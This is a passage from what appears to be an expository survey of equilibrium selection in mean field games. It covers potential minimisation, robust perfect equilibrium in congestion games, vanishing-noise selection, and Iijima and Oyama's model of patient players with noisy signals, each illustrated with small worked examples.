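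A simpler criterion is to select the equilibrium in which players' own costs are lowest. In this game it selects a different one, where the average stays at 0. But costs can change without affecting behaviour, and this can change which equilibrium is selected. In the earlier game with terminal reward tanh(m̄_T)·X_T, where m̄_T is the final average, and a horizon of 2, players get about 0.92 on average in the equilibria that end at ±1.92, and 0 in the one that stays at 0. Subtracting m̄_T² from everyone's payoff changes nobody's best response, because players take m̄_T as given, but the equilibrium at 0 then gives the highest payoff.

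The potential is a better guide to which equilibria finite games approach. In this example, the potential at a final average of M is ln cosh(M) − M²/4, which is about 0.33 at M = ±1.92 and 0 at M = 0. Subtracting m̄_T² from all payoffs does not affect the potential, because the differences in payoff between a player's options stay the same.

Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, prove a general result of this kind. In their games, a player's cost is half the integral of

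|α_t|² + |X_t + ∇f(m_t)|²,

plus a similar terminal term, where m_t is the average position of all players, including the player concerned. The finite game has no potential. Even so, its unique open-loop equilibrium makes the players' average position follow an optimal path for a separate control problem. That problem's cost is the potential of the mean-field game plus a correction of order 1/N, and its noise is of order 1/√N. As N grows, both the correction and the noise vanish, so limits of the finite equilibria minimise the potential. (Since players here minimise costs, this corresponds to maximising the potential when players maximise payoffs.)

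The minimiser is unique for almost every starting average. When symmetry leaves more than one, Cecchin and Dianetti show in several examples that the finite equilibria converge to a random choice among the minimisers with equal probabilities. In their games, equilibria with common noise also converge to minimisers of the potential as the noise vanishes. *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (2020) proves this for games with finitely many states and a specially constructed noise. Whether finite equilibria approach only minimisers in all potential games is still open.

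### Selection by mistakes

Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 to keep only equilibria that survive when players occasionally make mistakes. With a continuum of players, individual mistakes can cancel out. In an example from Chen and colleagues' *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games*, drivers choose between a highway and a narrow road. The highway always takes half an hour. The narrow road takes half an hour if at most half of the drivers use it, and r hours if a larger share r does. Half the drivers taking each road is an equilibrium, although the highway is never slower and may be faster.

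If every driver takes the wrong road with probability 1/n, the mistakes in the two directions cancel, so the split stays even and the equilibrium passes Selten's test. Chen and colleagues therefore also let drivers be slightly uncertain about the traffic. If drivers give any positive probability to the narrow road being crowded, they all prefer the highway, and the even split is no longer an equilibrium.

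A *robust perfect equilibrium* allows for a few irrational players, mistakes by everybody, and errors in the perceived population distribution. One exists in every game with finitely many actions and continuous payoffs. In congestion games where every road's travel time strictly increases with traffic, there is exactly one robust perfect equilibrium in which players with the same payoffs use the same strategy.

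This test removes needlessly risky choices but does not determine which equilibrium players reach in coordination problems. In the bus game with varied commuters, almost everyone has a strict preference in each of the three equilibria, so sufficiently small mistakes change few best responses. All three equilibria therefore pass the test, including the one at s = ½. In the mathematically similar bank game, the middle solution is not a limit of equilibria of finite games.

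Graber instead adds small random disturbances to players' movements and shrinks them to zero. In a smoothed version of the example with two groups, this selects the equilibrium in which everyone moves left if the initial average is below about ½, and the one in which everyone stays if it is above. But the limit need not be an equilibrium. Suppose players starting with an average of ½ want to move left by 1 only if the final average is zero or positive. No equilibrium exists, yet in the limit everyone moves left by ½.

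### Patient players with noisy information

In the games with noise in players' movements, the starting point largely determines which equilibrium is selected. Iijima and Oyama remove this dependence in games with two actions that are strategic complements. Newcomers see a noisy signal of current behaviour and then choose an action once and for all. Iijima and Oyama first let the population grow and then let the noise in the signals shrink. If players are patient enough, only one equilibrium remains, in which all newcomers choose the action that would be best if every split of the population between the two actions were equally likely.

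For the bus worth s, this average value is ½, more than the 0.4 from the old road. Everyone who arrives therefore takes the bus, even if it is empty at first. To see why, suppose newcomers take the bus only when their signal is above some cut-off κ. Use of the bus then grows towards 1 if it starts above a tipping point near κ, and falls towards 0 if it starts below. At the tipping point, the share of newcomers who take the bus equals the share already using it, which is about κ.

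Consider a newcomer whose signal is exactly κ. If nearby shares seem equally likely beforehand, this newcomer believes that use is above the tipping point with probability 1 − κ. A very patient newcomer expects an average share of (1 + κ)/2 over their stay if use grows, and κ/2 if it falls. The expected value of the bus is therefore

(1 − κ)(1 + κ)/2 + κ · κ/2 = ½.

For any κ, the newcomer at the cut-off strictly prefers the bus, so no such cut-off is an equilibrium. Always choosing the old road is not an equilibrium either, because a newcomer who sees a nearly full bus would take it. Even if all later arrivals avoid the bus, its average value over the newcomer's stay is about ½.

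This differs from selection in the two-state game, where the selected equilibrium always favours the initial majority. Players there can change state at any time and observe the others perfectly. The private shocks that separate equilibria in that game affect the population itself, whereas the noise in Iijima and Oyama's game affects what players know. With perfect observation, the continuum version of Iijima and Oyama's game has many equilibria, including the one that noisy signals select.

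Iijima and Oyama compare their result with Lawrence Blume's 2005 model of a finite population without observation noise. In Blume's model, too, sufficiently patient players always choose the same action. But that result requires each player to have a noticeable influence, and the model has several equilibria again when the population is a continuum.
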